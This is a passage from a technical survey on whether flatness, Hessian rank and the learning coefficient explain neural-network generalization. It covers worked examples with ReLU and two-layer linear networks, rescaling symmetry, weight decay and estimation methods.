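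The smallest example has one hidden unit and two weights. The inputs x are positive with a mean square of 1, the output is w₂·ReLU(w₁x), and the correct output is x. For positive weights the mean squared error is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

The minima form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, whose points are (a, 1/a). At such a point the Hessian has diagonal entries 2/a² and 2a² and off-diagonal entries 2. Its determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other equals the trace, 2(a² + 1/a²).

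| a | Trace | r | Effective dimension, α = 1 | Effective dimension, α = 100 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 200.02 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.5 |

The trace grows because the second weight shrinks. At a = 10 the second weight is 0.1, so adding 0.01 to it changes the output by 10 percent and raises the loss to 0.01, compared with 1 percent and 0.0001 at a = 1. Rescaling cannot make the effective dimension arbitrarily large, because it cannot exceed the rank. But the effective dimension is stable only if the cutoff is well below 4, the curvature at the flattest point. With a cutoff of 100, it rises from 0.04 at a = 1 to 0.67 at a = 10.

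The zero eigenvalue belongs to the rescaling direction. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Hessian of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every parameter setting that reproduces the true distribution. Each hidden unit can be rescaled separately, so each contributes one degenerate direction. A ReLU network that Lau and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 2,048 hidden units and 1,863,690 parameters, so rescaling accounts for only about 0.1 percent of the directions in its parameter space.

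For larger networks, Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling turns the Hessian H into DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/a for each first-layer parameter and a for each second-layer parameter. This divides the curvature along each first-layer parameter by a² and multiplies the curvature along each second-layer parameter by a². If the Hessian at a minimum is not zero, at least one of its diagonal entries is positive. A sufficiently small or large a makes that entry exceed any given bound, so the trace and largest eigenvalue exceed it too.

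In a network with several layers, Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling can raise at least r − n_min eigenvalues above any bound at once, where n_min is the number of parameters in the smallest layer. For a deep network with one small layer, this can be most of the nonzero eigenvalues, so tolerating a few steep directions and asking only whether most directions are flat may not avoid the problem.

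Definitions of flatness that don't use the Hessian have a related problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat region as a connected set of weights with nearly constant error. This region has infinite volume at every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the example, the region with loss below ε follows the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1, and its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = A is 2√ε log A, which grows without bound as A increases. Another definition uses the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. At (0.01, 100), lowering w₁ by 0.01 switches the unit off and raises the loss to 1. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a version of this definition restricted to a random subspace.

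The argument is about which weight settings exist, whether or not training reaches them. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so training from nearly equal positive weights ends near (1, 1), the flattest minimum. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which the minima that generalized well tended to be flatter. This correlation can hold among the solutions of one training procedure, but something other than curvature itself must then explain it, since rescaling the layers can change the curvature without changing the predictions.

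Other evidence that flatter solutions do not always generalize better does not depend on rescaling. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies two-layer ReLU networks for which some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that the solutions found with large datasets correspond to sharp minima of the loss on smaller datasets. In its high-dimensional experiments, none of the flat minima performed as well as these sharp minima.

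### What survives a change of variables

Rescaling is one way to rewrite a network in new parameters. For a general rewriting, let w = g(η), where η is the new list of parameters, and let J be the matrix of first derivatives of g. Dinh and colleagues derive the new Hessian at a minimum:

new Hessian = JᵀHJ.

If g is smooth and has a smooth inverse, its Jacobian J is invertible. Multiplying the Hessian by an invertible matrix on each side can change the eigenvalues but not how many of them are nonzero, so the rank stays the same.

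The formula holds at a minimum because the slope of the loss is zero there. Where the slope is not zero, the formula has a second term, the slope times the second derivatives of g. For example, f(w) = w has a second derivative of zero everywhere, but substituting w = e^η gives e^η, which is curved. If training stops before reaching a minimum, the Hessian rank can therefore depend on the choice of parameters.

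Rescaling the layers does not change the learning coefficient λ because, near a point, a smooth invertible map changes volumes only by factors between two positive constants, a fact also used in the proof of the rank bound. Lau and colleagues prove that λ and the multiplicity m are both unchanged, but note that the volume at a fixed tolerance is not. In the example, the strip of low loss around the curve has half-width √(ε/(a² + 1/a²)). The strip is about seven times narrower at a = 10 than at a = 1 for every tolerance ε, so the exponent is the same at both points.

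This difference matters little with enough data, but it grows without limit as a increases. For a small neighbourhood of fixed size, a strip seven times narrower adds log 7 ≈ 2 to the free energy. A difference of ½ in λ adds ½ log n, which is 4.6 for 10,000 examples. At a = 1,000, though, the narrower strip adds 6.6 compared with a = 1, which exceeds the effect of that difference in λ. The local volume at a given sample size can therefore change under rescaling even though λ does not. However, to find the probability of the function, a Bayesian sums over the whole curve of equivalent settings, and that total does not depend on which point training reached.

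The inverse must also be smooth. The map w = η³ is smooth and one-to-one, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. The map turns the loss w² into η⁶, which lowers the rank from 1 to 0 and, with a uniform prior on η, lowers λ from ½ to 1/6. If we instead carry the uniform prior on w over to η, the prior gains a factor of 3η², and the formula (q + 1)/(2k) gives (2 + 1)/6 = ½ again. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) likewise absorbs this volume factor into the prior when it states that λ is invariant under analytic changes of coordinates. A chain of three linear layers that share one weight makes the substitution w = η³. Using a uniform prior on that shared weight changes λ because it changes how much prior probability each function receives.

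### Correcting sharpness for scale

A natural fix is to measure changes in the weights relative to their size. Adaptive sharpness does this: it is the most the loss can rise when each weight changes by up to a fixed percentage. In the example, changes of up to 1 percent can raise w₁w₂ from 1 to at most 1.0201, so the loss rises to at most about 0.0004, whatever the value of a.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines the curvature of a layer with the size of its weights. For the second weight in the example, the squared weight times the curvature is (1/a²) × 2a² = 2 everywhere on the curve. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives the formula for the last layer of a classifier with cross-entropy loss, for one training example:

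κ = ‖h‖² Tr(WᵀPW), with P = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here h is the list of features that enter the last layer, W has one row of weights per class, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. If we multiply an earlier layer by a and divide W by a, h grows by a factor of a. The changes to h and W cancel in κ, but the ordinary trace for this layer, ‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²), grows by a factor of a².

The matrix WᵀPW is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the features, with the weights held fixed. Relative flatness therefore measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the features. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, describe the theory that links relative flatness to performance on new data. The theory divides the network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and assumes that labels vary smoothly and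 are locally constant in feature space. Under that assumption, a classifier that tolerates small changes in its features should also do well on nearby new examples. This is a reasonable account of generalization, but it replaces the original one, in which a flat minimum was simple because its weights needed few digits. The paper extends the measure to convolutional networks by deriving an exact formula for the trace when a final convolutional layer feeds into global average pooling, which averages each feature over the image.

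A measure that corrects for one symmetry may not correct for others. Researchers have often replaced κ with an upper bound that is easier to compute, ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²). Opazo shows that this bound can change even when the function does not. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all class scores equally, which leaves the probabilities and κ unchanged but can make the bound arbitrarily large. For two classes, one feature h = 1 and weights 1 and −1, κ and the bound are both 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights leaves κ at 0.42 but raises the bound to 42.4. Setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, doubles the bound on average over the choice of class, compared with weights centred on zero. Opazo fixes this by first subtracting the mean row from every row of W, which gives the smallest value the bound can take for that function.

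The defect affects experiments on whether flatness causes generalization. In 2025, Han and colleagues tested this by using the uncorrected bound as a training penalty. In 45 paired tests, Opazo applied one training step to models that computed the same function with different weights. The uncorrected penalty made the models' predictions diverge when the shift between the models was large, while the centred version kept the predictions aligned. Results obtained with the uncorrected penalty may therefore partly reflect an arbitrary choice of weights.

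Opazo also found a gap in a robustness guarantee that other researchers had derived from the bound. Low curvature at a minimum of the average loss does not by itself make individual predictions robust, because the slopes of the individual examples' losses cancel there but need not each be zero. In a dataset of three examples, a small change to the feature raised one example's loss by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit from the curvature formula.

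κ is also not invariant under every smooth change of variables. If we stored w₂ + 5 in place of w₂ in the two-weight example, the squared weight times the curvature would again depend on a. Information geometry gives a more complete correction, which measures distance in parameter space by its effect on the losses. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) defines this distance with C, the covariance matrix of the gradients of the individual losses, and replaces H with C⁻¹H. When C is invertible, any smooth invertible change of variables transforms C and H in the same way, so the eigenvalues of C⁻¹H do not change.

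This correction removes the preference for flatness. For large n, the expected squared distance between the trained and the optimal loss functions is Tr((C⁻¹H)⁻²)/n, which is smaller when the corrected curvature is larger. Shoham and colleagues therefore conclude that sharp minima are preferable in this geometry. They also prove that C = H for an unregularized model whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, if its errors are uncorrelated with certain derivatives of its outputs. C⁻¹H is then the identity matrix, and all minima are equally sharp. If H is degenerate, C has no inverse, and restricting both matrices to the r curved directions leaves r eigenvalues equal to 1, whose sum is the Hessian rank.

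### Weight decay

Shoham and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues mainly by pointing out that people train networks with weight decay. This adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, here (α/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Rescaling changes the penalty but not the network's function, so a rescaled setting is generally no longer a minimum of the loss plus the penalty. At (a, 1/a), the penalty is (α/2)(a² + 1/a²), which is α/4 times the trace, so in this example weight decay selects the flattest setting for the function. Shoham and colleagues conclude that good minima cannot be arbitrarily sharp under weight decay, as long as the model is not arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

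They also replace the trace with the effective dimension, using the weight-decay coefficient α as its cutoff, and relate the effective dimension to the generalization gap under conditions on the model's calibration. They add that as α goes to zero, the effective dimension tends to the rank, which rescaling cannot change.

That limit holds for a fixed matrix, but the minimum moves with α. In the example, the penalized loss has its minimum at w₁ = w₂ = √(1 − α/2), where the Hessian of the unpenalized loss has eigenvalues 4 − 3α and α. The second eigenvalue adds α/(α + α) = ½ to the effective dimension however small α is, so the effective dimension tends to 1.5, although the Hessian has rank 1 at (1, 1). The Fisher information matrix, which Shoham and colleagues use in their theorems for calibrated models, has only one nonzero eigenvalue at the same minimum, and its effective dimension tends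 to 1.

Weight decay makes sharpness a well-defined property of a function by singling out the setting with the smallest weights. In the example, if the correct output is sx for some positive s instead of x, the minima satisfy w₁w₂ = s and the trace is 2(w₁² + w₂²). The smallest value of the trace is 4s, so a flatter solution is a function with a smaller slope. The reply answers the rescaling argument for networks trained with weight decay, but the explanation now relies on small weights, and whether functions with small weights predict new data well depends on the data.

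### ReLU and the theorems about λ

Watanabe's free energy formula and Muta and Imaizumi's proof that r/2 ≤ λ both assume an analytic loss, meaning a power series represents it near every point. ReLU has a kink at zero, so neither result applies directly to ReLU networks. The kink doesn't matter in the two-weight example, because all inputs to the unit are positive near the minima and the loss there is a polynomial.

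If the correct output is zero instead of x, the kink affects the exponent. The loss is then w₁²w₂² for positive w₁ and zero for negative w₁, where the unit is off. The minima fill half the plane, so the low-loss area does not shrink to zero as ε does, and the exponent is 0. A non-constant analytic loss cannot behave like this, because its minima never fill a region.

If the volume follows a power law, the definition of λ through volumes still makes sense for a ReLU network, and the proof of invariance still works because it only compares volumes. However, there is no general guarantee that the power law holds and that its exponent controls the free energy. Some cases can be worked out individually. For example, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) studies the learning coefficients of three-layer ReLU networks. Murfet and colleagues ran experiments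 on small networks with ReLU and with SiLU, which satisfies the analyticity assumption but lacks the exact rescaling symmetry. They report that λ increased with the complexity of the true distribution relative to the model, as the theory predicts.

Estimating λ brings back some of the dependence on scale. Lau and colleagues' estimator takes small random steps around the trained weights and records how much the loss rises on average. They rescaled two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. To get this result, they had to use the known rescaling factor to set a different step size for each layer by hand, because a single step size would have been prohibitively small. They say the step sizes would have to be learned during sampling if the layers had very different, unknown scales.

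## Two-layer linear networks, where every measure can be computed exactly

In the two-weight ReLU example, each layer had a single weight. If each layer is a matrix instead, and there is no activation function, the network computes

y = UVx.

The matrix V turns p inputs into k hidden values, and U turns the hidden values into q outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression when k is smaller than p and q, because the product UV then has rank at most k. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, so a function of rank 1 uses only one combination of the inputs. The network computes only linear functions, but its loss has curved sets of minima that cross each other.

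Linear algebra gives every measure except the learning coefficient λ. The general method for finding λ is a resolution of singularities, which Hitchcock and Hoogland consider intractable for most models (*From Global to Local*, 2025). For reduced-rank regression, Aoyagi and Watanabe found λ for all layer sizes and all ranks of the true function in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation* (2005). *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculates λ for particular sizes and gets the same values. In 2024 Aoyagi published a formula for λ in linear networks of any depth.

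That formula is complicated, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) showed in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* that λ is half the codimension of the set of minima. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest piece of the set. For a general analytic loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. For example, the minima of x²y⁴ have codimension 1, but λ is ¼. That loss came from a network that used one weight twice. Linear networks with independent weights always attain the upper bound, so Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular".

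They also found that if the correct output is always zero, λ does not depend on the order of the layer widths. For example, λ is 3 both for a network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs (26 parameters) and for one with 3 inputs, 10 hidden units and 2 outputs (50 parameters).

### The rank of the Hessian

Suppose UV equals the target matrix T exactly, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1. The loss is then ‖UV − T‖², the sum of the squared entries of UV − T. If we add a small matrix A to U and a small matrix B to V, the product changes by AV + UB to first order, so the loss rises by ‖AV + UB‖² to second order. The Hessian rank r is therefore the number of independent matrices of the form AV + UB. The term UB supplies rank(U)·p of them and AV supplies rank(V)·q, but the two sets share rank(U)·rank(V). This gives

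r = rank(U)·p + rank(V)·q − rank(U)·rank(V).

In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) derived exact formulas for the rank of the Hessian in linear networks of any depth. They split the Hessian into a part that depends on how the outputs respond to the parameters and a part that is proportional to the remaining error, which is zero when the network fits the data perfectly. If every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, the first part has rank s(p + q − s), where p and q are the numbers of inputs and outputs and s is the smallest layer width, counting inputs and outputs as layers.

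For 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, this closed form gives 22. It does not apply when the network fits a function of rank 1, because U and V cannot then both have full rank. If U has rank 2 and UV has rank 1, V must have rank 1. The formula with separate ranks for U and V still applies.

When the network does not fit the data perfectly, the error part of the Hessian also contributes. Singh and colleagues give a formula, which they did not prove, for the total rank at random initialization. For this small network it gives 26, the full number of parameters, so the zero eigenvalues appear only as training removes the error. In larger linear networks the total rank grows with the sum of the hidden widths, whereas the parameter count grows with the products of neighbouring widths. The formula exactly matched the ranks of full Hessians that Singh and colleagues computed in 64-bit precision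 for randomly initialized linear networks, using image datasets with each image reduced to 64 numbers.

With tanh or ReLU activations, many eigenvalues that would be zero in a linear network are tiny instead. The linear formulas still roughly predicted where the large eigenvalues end. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions, that the Hessian at a perfect fit has at least one zero eigenvalue per active hidden unit. Rescaling alone accounts for this lower bound.

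### Three minima of one function

Muta and Imaizumi use the network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs as an example. The target has rank 1: it copies the first input to the first output and sets the other nine outputs to zero. One hidden unit is enough for this. In all three of the minima they study, the first hidden unit does the copying with weights of 1, and the minima differ only in how the spare unit is switched off:

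- Outgoing only: the spare unit sends its value to the second output with weight 1, but all its incoming weights are zero.
- Incoming only: the spare unit receives the second input with weight 1, but all its outgoing weights are zero.
- Disconnected: all the spare unit's weights are zero.

The nonzero Hessian eigenvalues depend on the singular values of U and V, which measure how much each matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. Each eigenvalue has the form 2(a² + b²), where a is one of the 10 singular values of U and b is one of the 3 singular values of V, counting zeros. All the nonzero singular values here are 1, so each nonzero eigenvalue is either 2 or 4. The log determinant is undefined at all three minima.

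| Measure | Outgoing only | Incoming only | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of U and V | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| d/2 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Trace | 32 | 46 | 26 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| r | 14 | 21 | 12 |
| r/2 | 7 | 10.5 | 6 |
| Half the effective dimension, α = 1 | 4.80 | 7.13 | 4.07 |
| Half the effective dimension, α = 0.001 | 7.00 | 10.50 | 6.00 |
| λ | 7 | 10.5 | 7 |
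| m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives ranks of 2·3 + 1·10 − 2 = 14, 1·3 + 2·10 − 2 = 21 and 1·3 + 1·10 − 1 = 12. The copying unit accounts for 12 curved directions at every minimum, and any others come from the spare unit. If only the spare unit's outgoing weights are nonzero, its three incoming weights must stay at zero, but changing one of them has the same effect as changing a weight of the copying unit, so the spare unit adds 2 directions. If only its incoming weights are nonzero, its ten outgoing weights must stay at zero, and it adds 9 for the same reason. If all its weights are zero, it adds nothing to second order, because a signal passes through the unit only if it has nonzero weights on both sides, so changing one weight has no effect.

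The measures rank the minima differently. The disconnected minimum is the simplest by trace, rank and effective dimension, but it has the same learning coefficient λ as the outgoing-only minimum. The largest eigenvalue and the parameter count are the same at all the minima.

### Why λ exceeds half the rank at the disconnected minimum

Near the disconnected minimum, a change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of 12 squares plus |a|²|b|². Here a is a list of nine parameters for the spare unit's outgoing weights, and b is a list of two for its incoming weights. Both lists leave out the weights whose effect the copying unit can reproduce. The term |a|²|b|² is a higher-dimensional version of x²y². It is zero if a = 0 or b = 0, so two sheets of minima cross at the disconnected minimum. The outgoing-only minimum is on the sheet b = 0, which has codimension 12 + 2 = 14. The incoming-only minimum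 is on the sheet a = 0, which has codimension 12 + 9 = 21.

The larger sheet, with codimension 14, contributes most of the low-loss volume, so λ = 14/2 = 7 at the crossing. Adding the learning coefficients of the separate terms gives the same value. An excess loss of |a|² alone has λ = 9/2, and |b|² alone has λ = 1. A product of terms in separate parameters has the smaller of their λ values, so |a|²|b|² adds 1 to the 6 from the squares. Since the two values differ, m = 1 and the volume law has no logarithm, unlike for x²y², where they are equal.

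The Hessian does not reflect these two extra directions because it describes a single point. We can move from the outgoing-only minimum to the disconnected one, keeping the loss at zero, by shrinking the spare unit's outgoing weight s from 1 to 0. Two of the eigenvalues equal 2s², so they shrink to zero, and the rank drops from 14 to 12 only at s = 0. Almost all minima near the disconnected one have at least 14 curved directions.

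The Bayesian posterior probability of a small ball around a minimum is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1, where n is the number of examples. The outgoing-only and disconnected minima have the same λ, so the ratio of their balls' probabilities stays constant as n grows. If half the rank were the correct exponent, the probability of the disconnected minimum's ball relative to the outgoing-only one would grow in proportion to n. Relative to the ball around the incoming-only minimum, both become more probable by a factor that is, up to constants, n^3.5, or about 30 billion for 1,000 examples.

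Training can favour the disconnected minimum for other reasons, such as weight decay. The squared weights at this minimum sum to 2, the smallest sum with which this network can compute the target, whereas those at the other two minima sum to 3. However, the disconnected minimum is not quite the flattest setting that computes the function. Multiplying U by 1.35 and dividing V by 1.35 lowers the trace from 26 to about 21.9, because each hidden unit has 10 outgoing weights but only 3 incoming ones. In the two-weight example, which had one input and one output, weight decay did select the flattest setting.

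### How λ depends on the target

Minima with different values of λ can compute the same function, but λ for the whole parameter space is the smallest of the local values, and this does belong to the function once the architecture is fixed. Aoyagi describes the minima with the smallest λ as the most efficient, because for large n they give the distribution closest to the truth. The formula has a simple form when the network has at least p + k outputs:

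λ = ½[t(p + q − t) + (p − t)(k − t)],

where t is the rank of the target. The first term counts the numbers needed to specify a matrix of rank t. The second is the cost of keeping the k − t spare units from responding to the p − t input directions that the target ignores.

The table compares three models with 3 inputs and 10 outputs. One is a single matrix, y = Wx, and the others have two layers. The network with 3 hidden units can compute exactly the same functions as the single matrix.

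| Rank of the target | λ, single matrix (30 parameters) | λ, 3 hidden units (39 parameters) | λ, 2 hidden units (26 parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 15 | 11.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | cannot represent it |

The single matrix is a regular model, so λ is half its parameter count for every target. Splitting it into two layers adds nine parameters but lowers λ for every target of rank below 3. If the outputs have Gaussian noise and the target has rank 1, a Bayesian predictor using the two-layer network has an expected excess loss of about 8/n on new data, compared with 15/n for the single matrix. In this case, the model with more parameters is expected to predict better, even though both models can compute the same functions.

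The table also shows simplicity bias. The volume of parameters whose function is within a squared error ε of the target is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. With 3 hidden units, λ is 3.5 higher for a rank-2 target than for a rank-1 target. At ε = 0.01, the volume around the rank-2 function is therefore smaller by a factor of about 10 million, up to constants, so weights drawn at random are much more likely to land near a low-rank function. With a single matrix, λ is the same for every function, so it creates no such bias.

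Lau and colleagues' lookup table example showed that a low λ need not mean a simple function. But in two-layer linear networks, λ increases with the rank of the function, which is a reasonable measure of a linear function's complexity. Lau and colleagues hoped to find this kind of link between λ and simplicity in neural networks generally. Here the link comes from factoring the function into two layers, and it is absent when the function is parameterized by a single matrix.

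### What a measure describes when the function is the same

The three minima in Muta and Imaizumi's example make identical predictions for every input, so they have the same loss on new data and the same generalization gap. A measure that differs between them is therefore not determined by the function alone.

Dinh and colleagues used the same reasoning against sharpness. Rescaling changes sharpness but not r or λ, yet each of these still varies among the three minima. A measure that is invariant under smooth changes of parameters has the same value however we write down a given neighbourhood of weights. It can still differ between two neighbourhoods with the same function at their centres, because in general no smooth invertible change of parameters turns one neighbourhood into the other.

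The rank and the local learning coefficient describe the neighbourhood of a minimum, so they depend on how the network implements the function as well as on which function it is. The rank counts the independent first-order changes to the function that small weight changes can produce. At the incoming-only minimum, the spare unit already receives the second input, so adding a small outgoing weight makes an output depend on that input. At the disconnected minimum, adding a single small weight to the spare unit has no effect. The local learning coefficient also reflects higher-order changes, such as the effect of adding a small incoming weight and a small outgoing weight together.

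The local measures may still be useful for prediction. A training procedure might reach neighbourhoods of low λ more often when the target is simple, and λ would then correlate with the loss on new data. Training on noisy data also leaves the weights near a minimum rather than exactly at it, and the neighbourhood determines which other functions the noise can produce. But λ can explain a trained network's performance only through such a connection, because networks that compute exactly the same function perform equally well, whatever their weights.

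### A generalization bound based on λ

Muta and Imaizumi use the neighbourhood to bound the generalization gap without assuming Bayesian learning. Their bound applies to every parameter setting in a ball of radius δ around a minimum of the population loss. It is derived from a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate the loss function of every network in the ball to within an error τ. If this number is small, the average of each of these functions can be estimated reliably from a sample, so the training loss must be close to the population loss for every network in the ball.

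For τ > Cδ², they prove

covering number ≤ (1 + 2G/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ),

where λ is the local learning coefficient at the centre of the ball. The constant G limits how quickly the loss on any one example changes along the curved directions. The theorem requires an analytic loss and a model that can reach the best possible population loss. It also requires that the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients is at most a constant times the Hessian. The last condition holds for the usual log loss when the model can represent the truth.

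The proof relies mainly on that condition. Along a direction with zero curvature, it forces the slope of every example's loss to be zero at the minimum. Moving in such a direction within the ball then changes each loss by at most Cδ². The proof allows for an error of this size, so it only has to cover the r curved directions, which gives a bound with exponent r. It uses the inequality r ≤ 2λ only afterwards, to replace r with 2λ.

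The Hessian rank therefore gives a bound at least as tight as the one from λ. At the outgoing-only and incoming-only minima, r equals 2λ and the two bounds coincide. At the disconnected minimum, the exponent is 12 with the rank and 14 with λ. The higher-order terms that raise λ above r/2 do not affect the covering argument, because the proof absorbs them into Cδ². At a minimum with a low rank and a much larger λ, using λ would make the bound unnecessarily loose. The theorem is evidence that a low λ goes with low complexity near a minimum, but not that λ is a better measure than the rank.

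The bound on the population loss follows from the covering number by a standard argument. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), every network in the ball satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λGB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where B is the largest loss on any example for any network in the ball. The square-root term does not contain the parameter count. It is proportional to √λ, so if the other constants were equal, it would be about 22 percent larger at the incoming-only minimum than at the outgoing-only one. However, the theorem allows δ, G, B and C to differ between minima, so a smaller λ does not by itself prove a smaller bound.

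The bound is also loose for this 26-parameter network. The population loss in the ball can never exceed B, but if G = B and λ = 7, the square-root term falls below B only with more than about 129,000 examples. At that sample size, the Bayesian excess λ/n is about 0.00005, although it measures something different.

The term Cδ² does not shrink as n grows, which is a further problem in Muta and Imaizumi's own example. The data there have no noise, so the loss is zero at the minimum and only of order δ² anywhere in the ball. With inputs between −1 and 1, the loss on any example is at most about 4δ² near the outgoing-only and disconnected minima, and about 5δ² near the incoming-only one. The constants chosen in the proof make Cδ² at least 16δ² in the final bound, so the bound is larger than any loss that can occur in the ball, however many examples there are. The theorem claims only that suitable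 constants exist, and a more careful choice might help in this example.

To apply the bound, one must also know that training ended within δ of a minimum of the population loss, which cannot be determined from the training data alone. Muta and Imaizumi present their result as theoretical support for experiments in which solutions with lower λ generalized better. The result supports those experiments for networks trained to within δ of such a minimum, and the Hessian rank would support them equally well.

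### GELU and ReLU networks

Muta and Imaizumi also compared λ with the Hessian in nonlinear networks, where λ has no known formula, so they estimated it by sampling. The networks had three inputs and one output, and the target was the zero function. Some used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. GELU is analytic and so satisfies the assumptions of their theorem. They tested networks with one hidden layer of 5 or 10 units and a network with five hidden layers.

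For each network they constructed five minima, all of which compute the zero function. In the first, every unit in the last hidden layer has zero outgoing weights. In each later minimum, one more of these units has its incoming weights set to zero instead of its outgoing weights. All other weights are random. As in the linear network, the Hessian rank varies between the minima. With one hidden layer of 5 units and no biases, the network has 20 parameters, and the ranks are 5, 7, 6, 5 and 4, found by counting the independent first-order changes to the output. Each unit with zero outgoing weight adds one to the rank, because changing that weight changes the output. The units with zero incoming weights together add three, one for each input, however many such units there are.

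In the GELU networks, twice the estimated λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues, with some fluctuations. The eigenvalues decreased gradually, so the plots did not show an exact rank. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using 2λ to decide which small eigenvalues to treat as zero. By the theorem, the true 2λ is at least the rank, but an estimate at a finite tolerance can be smaller, as with the loss δx² + x⁴. A cutoff based on the estimate could therefore discard directions with real but weak curvature. The results agree with the theorem, but they test a looser relation between an estimated λ and the number of eigenvalues that look large.

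The ReLU results did not clearly support the inequality. Muta and Imaizumi attribute this to the kink in ReLU, which violates the assumption of an analytic loss. The choice of minima makes the problem worse, because at four of the five, at least one unit has zero incoming weights. Every input to that unit therefore lies on the kink, where the loss does not have ordinary second derivatives. The Hessian eigenvalues computed at those points may poorly reflect how the loss rises nearby, so the experiment does not show whether the inequality holds for ReLU networks at minima away from the kink.

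## Estimating the measures in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters

Muta and Imaizumi could compute every Hessian eigenvalue of their small networks. For a network with 100 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, which would take up 40 million gigabytes at four bytes each. Researchers therefore estimate sharpness, rank and effective dimension without storing the matrix, and they estimate the learning coefficient λ by sampling weights near the trained ones. They test the λ estimates mainly on deep linear networks, because Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ at any size.

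### Curvature without the Hessian

We can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without computing the full matrix. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. We can approximate it by computing the gradient at two nearby points along v, subtracting, and dividing by the distance between them. This takes about twice as much computation as a single gradient.

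We can estimate the sharpness measures from products of the Hessian H with vectors. If we multiply a random vector by H many times, rescaling it after each step, it turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor by which H stretches it approaches the largest eigenvalue. Hutchinson's method (1990) estimates the trace by averaging vᵀHv over many vectors v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. Each diagonal entry of H contributes its full value because the entries of v square to 1, while the off-diagonal entries are multiplied by random signs and average out.

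Another way to estimate the trace is to add Gaussian noise to the weights and measure the average rise in loss. The noise must be large enough for the curvature to outweigh any remaining slope. In an experiment in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the changes in loss were centred near zero at a noise scale of 0.001 and almost all positive at 0.01.

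Repeated products also give an estimate of the spectrum, or how many eigenvalues there are of each size. The same paper reports the usual shape for trained networks, with a large bulk of eigenvalues around zero and a few large positive ones. This makes the rank hard to estimate, because a small change in the threshold for treating an eigenvalue as zero can reclassify many of them. Computing the full Hessian does not solve the problem, because rounding errors turn exact zeros into small nonzero numbers. The effective dimension is less sensitive because its cutoff is gradual.

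Bar, Mulayoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank*, avoid the spectrum altogether. They start at a minimum and repeatedly take a small gradient step plus random noise of variance σ² per unit of time, where time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In the simplest version of the method, the expected excess loss on a quadratic loss is

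(σ²/4) Σ (1 − e^(−2h_i t)).

The average increase in loss at first grows with slope ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. It later levels off at σ²/4 times the rank, because the weights spread less along steeper directions, just enough that each curved direction adds σ²/4. Multiplying the final average by 4/σ² therefore gives the rank.

Bar and colleagues tested this method on five-layer linear networks with up to 327,680 parameters, whose Hessian ranks are known. The typical error was between 0.3 and 6.9 percent, depending on the network. A threshold method that Ubaru and Saad published in 2016 underestimated the rank, with typical errors of 12 to 19 percent. For an image-denoising network with 753 parameters, the new method gave a rank of 133 and Ubaru and Saad's gave 34. The 133 largest eigenvalues of the computed Hessian made up over 98.5 percent of its trace, but this is weak evidence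 about the rank, because many small nonzero eigenvalues could make up the rest.

The method needs no explicit threshold, but the length of the run acts as one. With the settings used for the linear networks, the formula counts a direction with eigenvalue 1 as 0.84 of a direction and one with eigenvalue 0.1 as 0.18. The derivation also assumes a quadratic loss, so on the loss x⁴ the procedure would return a rank of ½ instead of 0.

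### The LLC estimator

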